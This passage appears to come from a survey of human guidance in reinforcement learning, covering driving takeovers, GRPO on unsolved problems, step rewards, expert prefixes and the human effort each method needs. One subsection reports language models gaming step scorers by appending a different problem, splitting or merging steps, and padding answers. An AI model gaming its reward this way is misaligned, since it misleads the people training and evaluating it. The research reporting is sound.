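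The simulator saves the car's state at the start of each episode and whenever a human hands back control. If the car then collides, leaves the permitted area or runs out of time, training continues as follows:

1. The software sets the car back to the last saved state.
2. A human takes over with a keyboard and may let the agent drive part of the way.
3. If the car parks successfully, the software stores the correction together with the agent's failed attempt. If not, the human can try again or discard the attempt.
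4. The actor and critic train on these pairs as well as on ordinary driving.

Each stored correction ends in a successful park, so the critic can connect the human's actions to the reward for parking. This avoids the problem with short takeovers in the corridor, after which the agent fails again before any reward arrives. The method combines human corrections with shaping, using dense rewards for lining up with the parking space. Yu and colleagues report better success rates, efficiency and safety in the simulator and on a physical vehicle. Rewinding is possible only in simulation.

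Human corrections can also improve a driver that someone else has already trained. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, did this for three existing agents in CARLA, including LMDrive, which uses a language model to follow driving instructions. People took over with a keyboard when an agent made a mistake. A small network learned to imitate their corrections and to predict the probability P that the agent needs one. The car's action is then a blend of two policies:

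P · (imitated human action) + (1 − P) · (original agent's action)

Shi and colleagues added flipped and rotated copies of the images from takeovers, which brought the training data to 200,000 frames. About one in five samples contained a human intervention. The method is a form of behaviour cloning with DAgger, so it uses no reward.

The table shows LMDrive's results before and after this training. The driving score is multiplied by the violation score, which is 1 for a drive without violations and lower for worse driving.

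| Routes | Driving score | Route completed | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 27.0 → 35.6 | 46.9% → 54.8% | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| Short | 50.4 → 64.0 | 61.2% → 73.1% | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Very short | 52.1 → 72.6 | 64.7% → 79.9% | 0.79 → 0.92 |

All three agents got higher driving scores on every type of route. Their violation scores got worse on the long routes, although Shi and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction in traffic violations. The cars drove further on these routes and so had more chances to break a rule, but the results don't show that they became safer there.

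Ongoing corrections mattered a great deal. When Shi and colleagues trained the network once on a fixed set of recordings, the driving score on long routes was only 12.7, less than half of LMDrive's original score. A small amount of human intervention data, at most 1,500 frames, did not help on these routes either, giving a score of 26.5, slightly below the original.

### Driving agents that learn without people

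Driving agents can also become very capable without human guidance if they get enough simulated experience. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a policy by *self-play*, in which the agent learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. The cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres in the Gigaflow simulator. One machine with eight graphics processors can simulate 42 years of driving per hour. At that rate, it takes well under a tenth of a second to simulate as much driving as the Tianjin campus experiment produced.

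The policy in "Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" never saw human driving during training, yet it achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, including tests with recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. CaRL also needed no human guidance, but it used 300 million training steps.

The unguided agents in the guidance studies trained for at most a million steps, a three-hundredth of CaRL's experience. The studies therefore show that guidance is valuable when experience is limited to tens of thousands of steps, but not that a guided agent would beat an unguided one trained for as long as a fast simulator allows.

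Self-play needs a hand-written reward, and Distelzweig and colleagues found that an agent trained only with copies of itself may drive badly among other cars. The agent in Gigaflow also receives the positions of other road users directly, whereas a real car must estimate them from its sensors.

Human guidance can help most on physical vehicles, where experience is slow to collect and crashes do damage. Yet most of the experiments with guided driving took place in simulators, where an unguided agent can crash thousands of times without damaging anything.

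## Expert solutions and step rewards in language-model training

A language model can fail thousands of times without damaging anything, but on a hard problem every attempt may be wrong. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, the model writes an answer and a program returns 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is the policy, each action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and the state is the problem plus the text so far. An answer may be thousands of tokens long, with only one reward at the end.

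### When every sampled answer fails

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for this training, has no critic. It samples a group of G answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

Many versions also divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, if one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 0.94 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.06. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

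*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) points out that if each answer is correct with probability p, a group of G answers contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.1, 18.5% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, according to *I-SDPO* (2026). At p = 1/10,000, only about one group in 626 contains a correct answer. If ten such groups are sampled for a problem during training, there is a 98% chance that none of them contains a correct answer.

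This is a plateau, where the slope is positive but its estimate is almost always exactly zero. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes the resulting learning curve, in which hard problems stay unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable.

Problems that a model fails on every attempt are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training collection. It failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems.

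One fix, proposed in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1, regardless of the other answers in its group. On average, this raises the chance that at least one of G answers is correct. But when p, the chance that a single answer is correct, is tiny, the gradient of the group's chance is only about G times the gradient of p, which is also tiny. The update mostly pushes the model away from particular wrong answers without showing it a right one.

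Qu and colleagues tried three other ways to encourage exploration on problems the model had failed 128 times. They added an entropy bonus, allowed larger updates towards rare successes, and rewarded the model for getting at least one of k answers right. None made more of the hard problems solvable, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

Easier problems can help, but only if they require the same skill. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a path in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded until they added graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data, after which it learned the original task too. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches. Graphs with five branches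 of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up the answer directly.

When Qu and colleagues mixed general easy problems with their hard ones, the share of hard problems that the model could solve within 16 attempts fell from 32.9% to 23.8%. They attribute the drop to ray interference, the tendency of skills that already earn reward to crowd out the others.

### Scoring the steps of an answer

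Reward shaping offers another way to get a signal from failed answers. A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. One natural score uses V(s), the probability of reaching the right answer from a partial answer s. A step from s to s′ then earns

V(s′) − V(s)

Rewarding each step by the change in the chance of success is the potential-based bonus with Φ = V and γ = 1. A step that raises the chance from 20% to 50% receives a reward of 0.3, and a mistake that then cuts it to 5% receives −0.45.

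VinePPO estimates V by sampling several completions from each partial answer. This shows which step of a mixed set of answers mattered, but if no completion ever succeeds, V is zero everywhere and so is every step score. VinePPO failed on the graph task for this reason. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried estimating V with stronger models, which solved 65% or 85% of the graphs. At least half of the steps got a non-zero score, but the model being trained often degenerated into repeating characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the model being trained, which makes sense because a weak model may be unable to finish a partial answer that a strong one can.

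An expert solution can supply the missing information. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) show the solution to a judge, which is a copy of the original model, but hide it from the model being trained. The judge rates how far an answer has progressed along the lines of the solution, and they rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1. In one version, each segment after the first gets the change in rating, s_t − s_(t−1). The first segment gets s₁ − s_T, where s_T is the rating of the complete answer. The segment scores add up to zero, so a model can't raise the total by writing more segments. However, the first segment gets a negative score whenever the complete answer is rated higher than the first segment was.

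Training began with problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 64 times, then switched to the ordinary reward for correct final answers. This preparation led to better results than copying the expert solutions, ordinary GRPO or self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information teaches the original.

Ordinary software tests can replace the judge in scoring agents that carry out tasks on a computer. *T1* (2026) checks each requirement of a task separately, so an agent that meets only some of them still earns a partial reward.

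### How models exploit step scorers

A learned scorer makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning finds them. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways in which models raised their scores without solving more problems:

- **Changing the subject.** The model appended a different problem to its answer, and the scorer evaluated that one. Rewards were perfect while accuracy on the test problems was close to zero.
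- **Splitting steps.** When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the model broke simple operations into many pieces. Suppose an answer has three correct steps and one wrong one. Splitting the correct steps into 19 raises the share from 75% to 95%, and the reward from 0.30 to 0.38.
- **Merging steps.** When the reward was divided by the number of steps, the model wrote its entire solution as a single step.

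By splitting steps, the model collects credit for progress it hasn't made, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) found a similar pattern with two existing scorers. The model learned to write longer answers that scored highly, while its accuracy fell. Rewarding the change in how useful the partial answer was gave steadier improvement.

### Steps that a proof checker verifies

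In formal mathematics, software can check steps without a learned scorer. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs written as a sequence of commands called *tactics*. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used its error messages to score every tactic:

| Tactic | Score |
|---|---|
| Any tactic in a valid proof | 1 |
| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.05 |
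| At or after the first error | −0.1 |

The method subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at each tactic's first token, which normally names the tactic. All tactics after an error get the lower score because they build on an invalid step.

If all four sampled proofs of a theorem fail, the ordinary advantages are zero, but each tactic before the first Lean error still gets −0.05, and each tactic from that error onward gets −0.1. The model therefore becomes less likely to repeat any of these tactics, especially those with the larger penalty. The group now provides a training signal, but that signal doesn't identify which tactic would have worked.

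Kim and Yun trained two provers, each with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 theorems. The table shows the percentage of test theorems proved in at least one of 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
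| Final result only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic scores to the final result improved performance by 0 to 1.3 points. The largest gain, for STP-Lean on MiniF2F, is more than twice the standard deviation of either result (0.5). DeepSeek-Prover's gains of 0.4 and 0.9 points are about as large as the standard deviations of the results without tactic scores (0.4 and 0.8). Tactic scores alone did little, so the model still has to learn from the final result what the steps are for. The tactic scores take almost no extra computation, because Lean checks the proofs anyway.

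Kim and Yun interpret their scores as approximating potential-based shaping, where the ideal potential is the probability that a partial proof can still be completed. That potential rises as long as the tactics are valid and falls to zero at the first error. They also show that the scores along any single proof can be written as differences of a potential, which is true of any list of numbers. The invariance theorem requires one potential that holds for all proofs, and none exists here because the same tactic after the same partial proof scores 1 or −0.05 depending on what the model writes later. Kim and Yun therefore do not claim that the optimal policies are guaranteed to stay the same.

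Another weakness is that Lean checks whether a step is allowed, not whether it helps. In a failed proof of a 2019 Olympiad problem about an unknown function, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, then called a tactic for linear arithmetic that can't handle such functions. Only this last tactic got the larger penalty, because the substitutions were valid, even though they didn't advance the proof.

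### Copying expert solutions

Developers can also train the model on complete expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins. This is behaviour cloning, which language-model researchers call *supervised fine-tuning* or SFT. It can enable a model that never solved a problem to solve it occasionally, and GRPO can then raise the success rate.

LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead adds the expert's answer to the group during reinforcement learning. Each group has seven of the model's own answers and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. If all seven fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the expert answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero, so imitation fades as the model improves, without a schedule.

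The model still has trouble learning tokens to which it assigns a low probability, because the gradient for a token shrinks as its probability x falls. LUFFY replaces x in the objective with x/(x + 0.1), which makes the gradient about eight times larger for a token with a probability of 1%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with LUFFY, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone and 48.2 for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's training reward fell to zero without expert answers and rose steadily with them.

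The comparison with SFT was wrong. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found a bug in the software used for LUFFY's SFT baseline. The software computed gradients for each batch in several parts but passed only the first part to the optimiser. A second, less serious bug gave the wrong weights to answers of different lengths. They fixed both bugs and reran the comparison, using five of the six benchmarks for Llama.

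| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |

Even LUFFY's original score of 50.1 is below that of SFT alone. The Llama results suggest this is because the model already solved about 60% of its training problems when reinforcement learning began after SFT, whereas with LUFFY it never exceeded 30%. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once per model, but the gaps are much larger than the variation between their own runs. They did not test whether LUFFY would help a model that had already been through SFT.

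### Starting from part of an expert solution

Training a model to copy expert solutions can also do harm. Qu and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times, along with expert solutions, such as ones written by people. Their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), gives the model the beginning of a solution and asks it to continue, which is similar to starting episodes from states along a demonstration. For each problem, they choose the shortest prefix from which the original model succeeds at least once. Only half of the training prompts include the prefix, and the model never trains on the expert's own words.

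The table shows success rates without any prefix. The hard problems are the ones used in training, while HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| GRPO with prefixes (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
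| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Prefixes raised the rate of solving a problem within 16 attempts by almost 10 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, and largely prevented the damage from easy problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on full solutions made the model worse at HMMT than before training. Reinforcement learning after SFT solved almost no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

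This seems to contradict Limozin and colleagues, but the two studies used different teachers and students. Limozin and colleagues' models were poor at competition mathematics and copied long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Qu and colleagues started with a model that already reasoned well, and they think the expert solutions disrupted its reasoning because the style was very different. They also tried LUFFY on these problems but couldn't get it to train stably.

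Qu and colleagues propose that practice with a prefix helps the model even without the prefix because the model often restates and rechecks earlier steps. They think this teaches it to continue from positions that it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. It then solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it.

A fixed prefix reveals more of the solution than the model needs as it improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the prefix length during training to keep the success rate, p, near 50%. The strength of the signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 1/10,000. In the last fifth of training, the prefixes shrink to nothing. The method solved 2.1 times as many new problems as GRPO with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as many with a 1.7-billion-parameter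 model, using the same amount of computing apart from a one-off calibration.

The prefix must leave enough of the solution for the model to generate. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) shows that using a nearly complete prefix, or no prefix on a hard problem, amounts to learning from the expert solution alone.

### What helps on problems the model never solves

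Whether a problem counts as unsolvable depends on how many tokens and attempts the model gets. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reduced the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6% just by raising the length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Even 128 failures don't prove that the model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. This helps explain why ordinary GRPO made progress on Qu and colleagues' hard set.

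More sampling therefore works when success is rare but possible. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers. When the training problems were hard, larger groups consistently increased the share of test problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts. When they were easy, larger groups could reduce that share, because the model overfitted to familiar solutions. But the number of answers needed rises quickly as p, the probability that an answer succeeds, falls. At p = 1/10,000, an even chance of at least one success takes about 6,900 answers, while with a prefix that raises p to 1/2, it takes only one answer.

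Of the three approaches, expert prefixes have the clearest evidence on problems that the model has repeatedly failed. Step scores that depend on successful completions don't help on these problems. The Lean scores don't depend on successful completions, but Kim and Yun tested them on general benchmarks rather than on theorems their provers had never proved. ExpRL's step scores did help on problems the model had repeatedly failed, but its main comparison is with SFT, GRPO and self-distillation, so it doesn't show whether an expert solution helps more as a reference for a judge or as a prefix.

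Qu and colleagues expect prefixes of expert solutions to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to continue them, in which case it may have to train on the expert's text itself.

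## The human effort each method needs

Reward shaping requires an engineer to revise the reward between training runs, demonstrations require someone to record examples before training, and takeovers require a supervisor to be present while the agent learns. Studies measure this work in different units, such as reward revisions or percentages of steps, and most leave part of it out.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

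*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 expert practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, design a reward in one-hour sessions.

The task is set in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them as possible hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had to choose just four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

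Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53% ended up with one that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this sensible-looking ranking is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on most steps. In the worst layout the food is nine steps away, so an agent that sets out has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it is thirsty again.

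Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over an episode. Untrained people in Knox and Stone's experiments made the same mistake when their generous praise made looping rewarding for the agent. Almost all participants (97%) also added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn the task from a plain reward for not being hungry.

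An engineer who changes the learning algorithm may have to redesign the reward function. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

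The participants ran into this problem too. Twenty-two of them had tried several reward functions and settled on one that worked in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. A DQN-type agent spent about 138,000 training steps without hunger using one participant's early function, but about 1,000 using the final one.

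### Making rewards easier to tune

Potential-based rewards can reduce the tuning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run. They added three hints to the task reward to encourage an upright torso, a certain body height and symmetrical legs. At every step, the agent received each hint's score in the direct version and only the change in that score in the potential-based version.

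They then varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large weights on the direct rewards, the robot followed the hints instead of running well. The hint to keep the torso upright did the most harm, because a runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns. The potential-based rewards were far less sensitive to their weights. They sped up learning only slightly, so their main benefit was easier tuning.

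Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the exact formula, so they left the discount factor out of the bonus. This gives up the invariance guarantee, but not by much, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the usual potential-based bonus. The remainder is a direct reward equal to only 1% of the potential when γ = 0.99. Even if an engineer sets the potential's weight ten times too high, this reward is only a tenth of the original potential at each step.

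Each training run took about 30 minutes, so every retry an engineer avoids saves at least that much waiting. The experiment did not measure how many hours of tuning the potential-based form saves.

### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can do some of the trial and error itself. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and had it write a shaping reward as a short Python function. They trained a PPO agent with this function for 500 episodes and used simple rules to check the result for signs of trouble. The model then revised its function up to three times, so each reward took one to four calls.

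First attempts often failed because of *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for routine actions outweigh the task reward. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. In other cases the model made errors about the software, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions. Occasionally the bonuses were too small to matter.

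The checks warn the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task if the training results show an average reward above 0.5 but a success rate below 20%. They warn that the bonuses may be too weak if the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.

The table gives success rates in five grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After revisions | Written by people |
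|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 (find a key, open a door, reach the goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (search a corridor with a locked room) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (open a door, fetch a box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap (cross a strip of lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal in one of four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

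In DoorKey, the outcome depended almost entirely on which function the model wrote. The success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 points across different functions from the same prompt, but only 0.3 points across retraining runs with the same function. Generating three functions and keeping the best one after a short trial raised the success rate to 92.3%. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents without shaping did best, so the effort of writing a reward was wasted there.

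The warnings seem to matter less than the general advice that comes with them. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the success rate and average reward, its revised functions reached 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. When they added a list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of the specific function, the revised functions reached 87.6% and 70.7%. The full method scored higher still, but the difference could be due to chance.

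In a stricter test, the model received the list and a complete description of the software before its first attempt. Revision then made no statistically reliable difference in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks. Stronger models also needed less revision. Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% in DoorKey and 84.2% in KeyCorridor on the first attempt, and 99.9% in both after revision.

People still have to write the task description, give the reward function access to facts such as what the agent is carrying, and choose checks that suit the task. A poorly chosen check can do harm. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, there is no "success" to record, so the success rate was always zero. The software warned every time that the agent was exploiting bonuses, and the model removed useful parts of its reward. The resulting agents averaged a return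 of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained without shaping for the same number of episodes.

### Potentials from image comparisons

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a person supplies only a short description of the goal. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's training and picks the one closer to the goal in each pair. A network learns a score from these choices, much as Christiano and colleagues' method does from human comparisons. This score then serves as the potential in reward shaping.

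The model's choices were often wrong, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across seven simulated robot tasks. Always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever image was placed second. Only 59% of the labels were correct in the button-pressing task, but agents still learned it faster than with a detailed reward written by people. Shaping helped only a little in opening a door and a drawer, where the model did no better than chance.

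The potential-based form makes these errors less harmful. Agents sometimes settled on poor behaviour, including in the button task, when the learned score was added directly to the reward instead. In a separate test with the door, where every label was deliberately wrong, agents with the potential-based bonus started out worse than unshaped ones but still learned the task.

A language model can also break a task into subgoals and score progress towards each one. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a model planned 20 grid tasks. Its plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that people had listed, and each plan included about five unnecessary ones. In a small training test, the software that checks whether a subgoal is complete did not recognise the plans' wording, so a person would still have to match that wording to what the software accepts.

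### Recording examples and supervising training

People finish recording demonstrations before training starts. A few recordings may be enough for an easy task but not for one that requires precise contact. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large pretrained robot policy on 20 demonstrations per task. The fine-tuned policy picked up an eggplant in 95% of attempts but inserted a tube in 30% and a computer memory module in 10%.

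HIL-SERL, which combines demonstrations with takeovers, succeeded in 60% of attempts with the tube and 85% with the memory module. It needed an operator to control the robot for about 30% of the training steps. Deng and colleagues argue that most of this work comes from attempts that are safe but making no progress.

A supervisor has to keep watching even when not intervening. Liu et al. (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that fatigue limits how long training under human supervision can last. The driving experiments with Hug-DRL support this, since participants rated continuous supervision as much harder work than intermittent supervision.

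### Agents that ask for help

If the agent can detect when it needs help, the supervisor can do something else in the meantime. A common approach trains several copies of the policy and requests help when their proposed actions differ widely. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show how this can fail in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned, the copies proposed similar actions, so the agent did not request the help it needed. Later it requested help on a bend it could already handle.

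Their method, AIM, predicts whether a human would intervene. For each state in which a person has shown the right action, training moves a network's output towards

- −1 for the person's action
- +1 for the agent's current action, if it differs from the person's by more than a set amount

The agent requests help when the network's output for its chosen action exceeds a threshold, and takes back control once its own choice is close enough to the person's. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions differ from the person's, so it requests help less often. The network also passes its values back from later steps to earlier ones, as a critic does, so the agent can request help before it makes a mistake.

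Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in takeover effort and learning efficiency over ThriftyDAgger, a method based on disagreement between copies of the policy. A person still has to watch the first few episodes to provide the initial examples. On a real road, a request to take over may also come too late for someone who has stopped paying attention.

The agent should also consider whether a person could help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot predicts how well it would do alone and how much an intervention would help. This method outperformed fixed rules in simulation. In a study with a physical robot, it improved exploration and reduced the supervisors' workload.

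Reward shaping can teach language-model agents when to ask a person a question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives an agent a reward for each question it asks, based on whether the question was needed. After training, agents asked fewer unnecessary questions, missed fewer necessary ones, and completed more tasks. Agents trained only on database queries got better at asking questions in software engineering, and vice versa.

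### Replacing the operator with software

Software can also make many of the corrections itself. Deng and colleagues' UniIntervene estimates the robot's progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

risk = (1 − V) · Σ (ε − recent change in V)

The sum gives more weight to the latest steps. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the robot has made no progress for ten steps. Without the weights, the risk is 0.14 if V is stuck at 0.3, but only 0.02 if it is stuck at 0.9, when the robot has almost finished. When the risk is high enough, the software looks up a similar situation from past takeovers and steers the robot towards a state that led to success. Over five tasks, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised the success rate from 81% to 88%.

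UniIntervene learns when and how to intervene before training begins and does not change afterwards, although the robot's needs change as it improves. Its successor adapts during training. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train a scheduler that repeatedly chooses who controls the robot for the next stretch of steps:

- the policy that is learning the task
- a controller that steers the robot's hand back to the path of a successful demonstration
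- a task-specific program that locates the objects and carries out a sequence of movements, such as opening the gripper and trying again

The scheduler is itself a reinforcement learner. Its reward is the task reward earned during the stretch, minus penalties for using either form of help and for taking a long time. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the penalty for help is 0.1. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time alone and 80% with help, the scheduler should choose help, which gives an expected reward of 0.7. Once the policy succeeds 75% of the time alone, the scheduler should leave it in control.

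UniIntervene++ reserves some periods in which the policy has to act alone, because a scheduler that always chose help could not detect that the policy had improved. These periods become longer if the robot makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, and shorter if it strays or does something unsafe. Whatever the robot does with help goes into the replay buffer alongside the demonstrations, and the policy learns from it with the ordinary HIL-SERL algorithm.

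Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks with a physical robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. Liu et al.'s method, AutoSERL, guides the robot with a single demonstration.

| Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

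The longest training run, in which the robot learned to transfer a ring, took 131 minutes. A person controlled the robot for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate of 39% for this task, a person would control the robot for about 51 minutes in a run of the same length. During training, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

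The robot still received a lot of help, but nearly all of it came from software. A person or one of the two automatic controllers controlled the robot for 56% of the steps on average. When no human corrections were given, the robot never learned to transfer the ring or fold the towel without the task-specific program. Engineers therefore have to prepare a program and an object detector before training, and the 0.8% does not include this work. Someone also has to be present to stop the robot if it does something unsafe.

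### Effort by method

The table collects effort figures from this section and earlier ones.

| Method | Task | Human effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | Food and water grid | 4.1 reward functions tried in an hour, with 53% of final versions flawed | Booth and colleagues |
| Hand-written reward | Simulated backflip | 2 hours | OpenAI |
| Comparing clips | Simulated backflip | About 900 comparisons in under an hour | OpenAI |
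| Reward written by a language model | Grid tasks | Task description and software access, then 1 to 4 model calls | Wang and colleagues |
| Demonstrations | Seven simulated robot tasks | 3 to 150 recordings per task | Asayesh and colleagues |
| One demonstration | Montezuma's Revenge | A recording of 15 minutes of play | Salimans and Chen |
| Demonstrations and takeovers (HIL-SERL) | Assembly and other robot tasks | 20 to 30 recordings, then 1 to 2.5 hours of supervised training | Luo and colleagues |
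| Demonstrations and takeovers (HIL-SERL) | Five robot tasks | 34.3% of steps | Deng and colleagues |
| Demonstrations and takeovers (HIL-SERL) | Five robot tasks, three of them the same | 54.0% of steps | Lin and colleagues |
| Automatic corrections (UniIntervene++) | The same tasks as in the row above | 0.8% of steps, plus a task-specific program | Lin and colleagues |
| Takeovers (Hug-DRL) | Simulated overtaking | 14.9% of steps with intermittent supervision, 25% with continuous | Wu and colleagues |
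| Takeovers (H-DSAC) | Driving on campus roads | Just under 3 hours with a driver ready to take over | Li and colleagues |

These figures cannot be ranked from least to most effort. Even the same method on the same task can produce very different numbers. When a robot learned to wipe a whiteboard with HIL-SERL, the operator controlled 30.5% of the steps in one study and 63.1% in another, although both studies came from the same university and used the same model of robot arm. Operators decide for themselves when to step in, and some wait longer than others.

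A percentage also depends on how long training lasts. The driver who supervised HAIM-DRL steered for 26% of a 30,000-step run, but the same amount of steering would be 0.8% of a million-step run. These percentages leave out the time people spend watching, resetting the scene and preparing software.

The methods also require different skills. Most drivers can take over a steering wheel, but even people trained in reinforcement learning often made mistakes when designing a reward with four numbers. The agents' performance differed as well, so a method that took less effort may have produced a worse policy.

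The backflip is the only task in the table with times for both a hand-written reward and human feedback, and human feedback took less than half as long.

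## How learners inherit experts' mistakes

Human help takes hours of supervision and can also limit how well an agent performs. People take longer routes than necessary, react late and steer clumsily, and an agent that learns from them may keep these habits even after it becomes able to do better.

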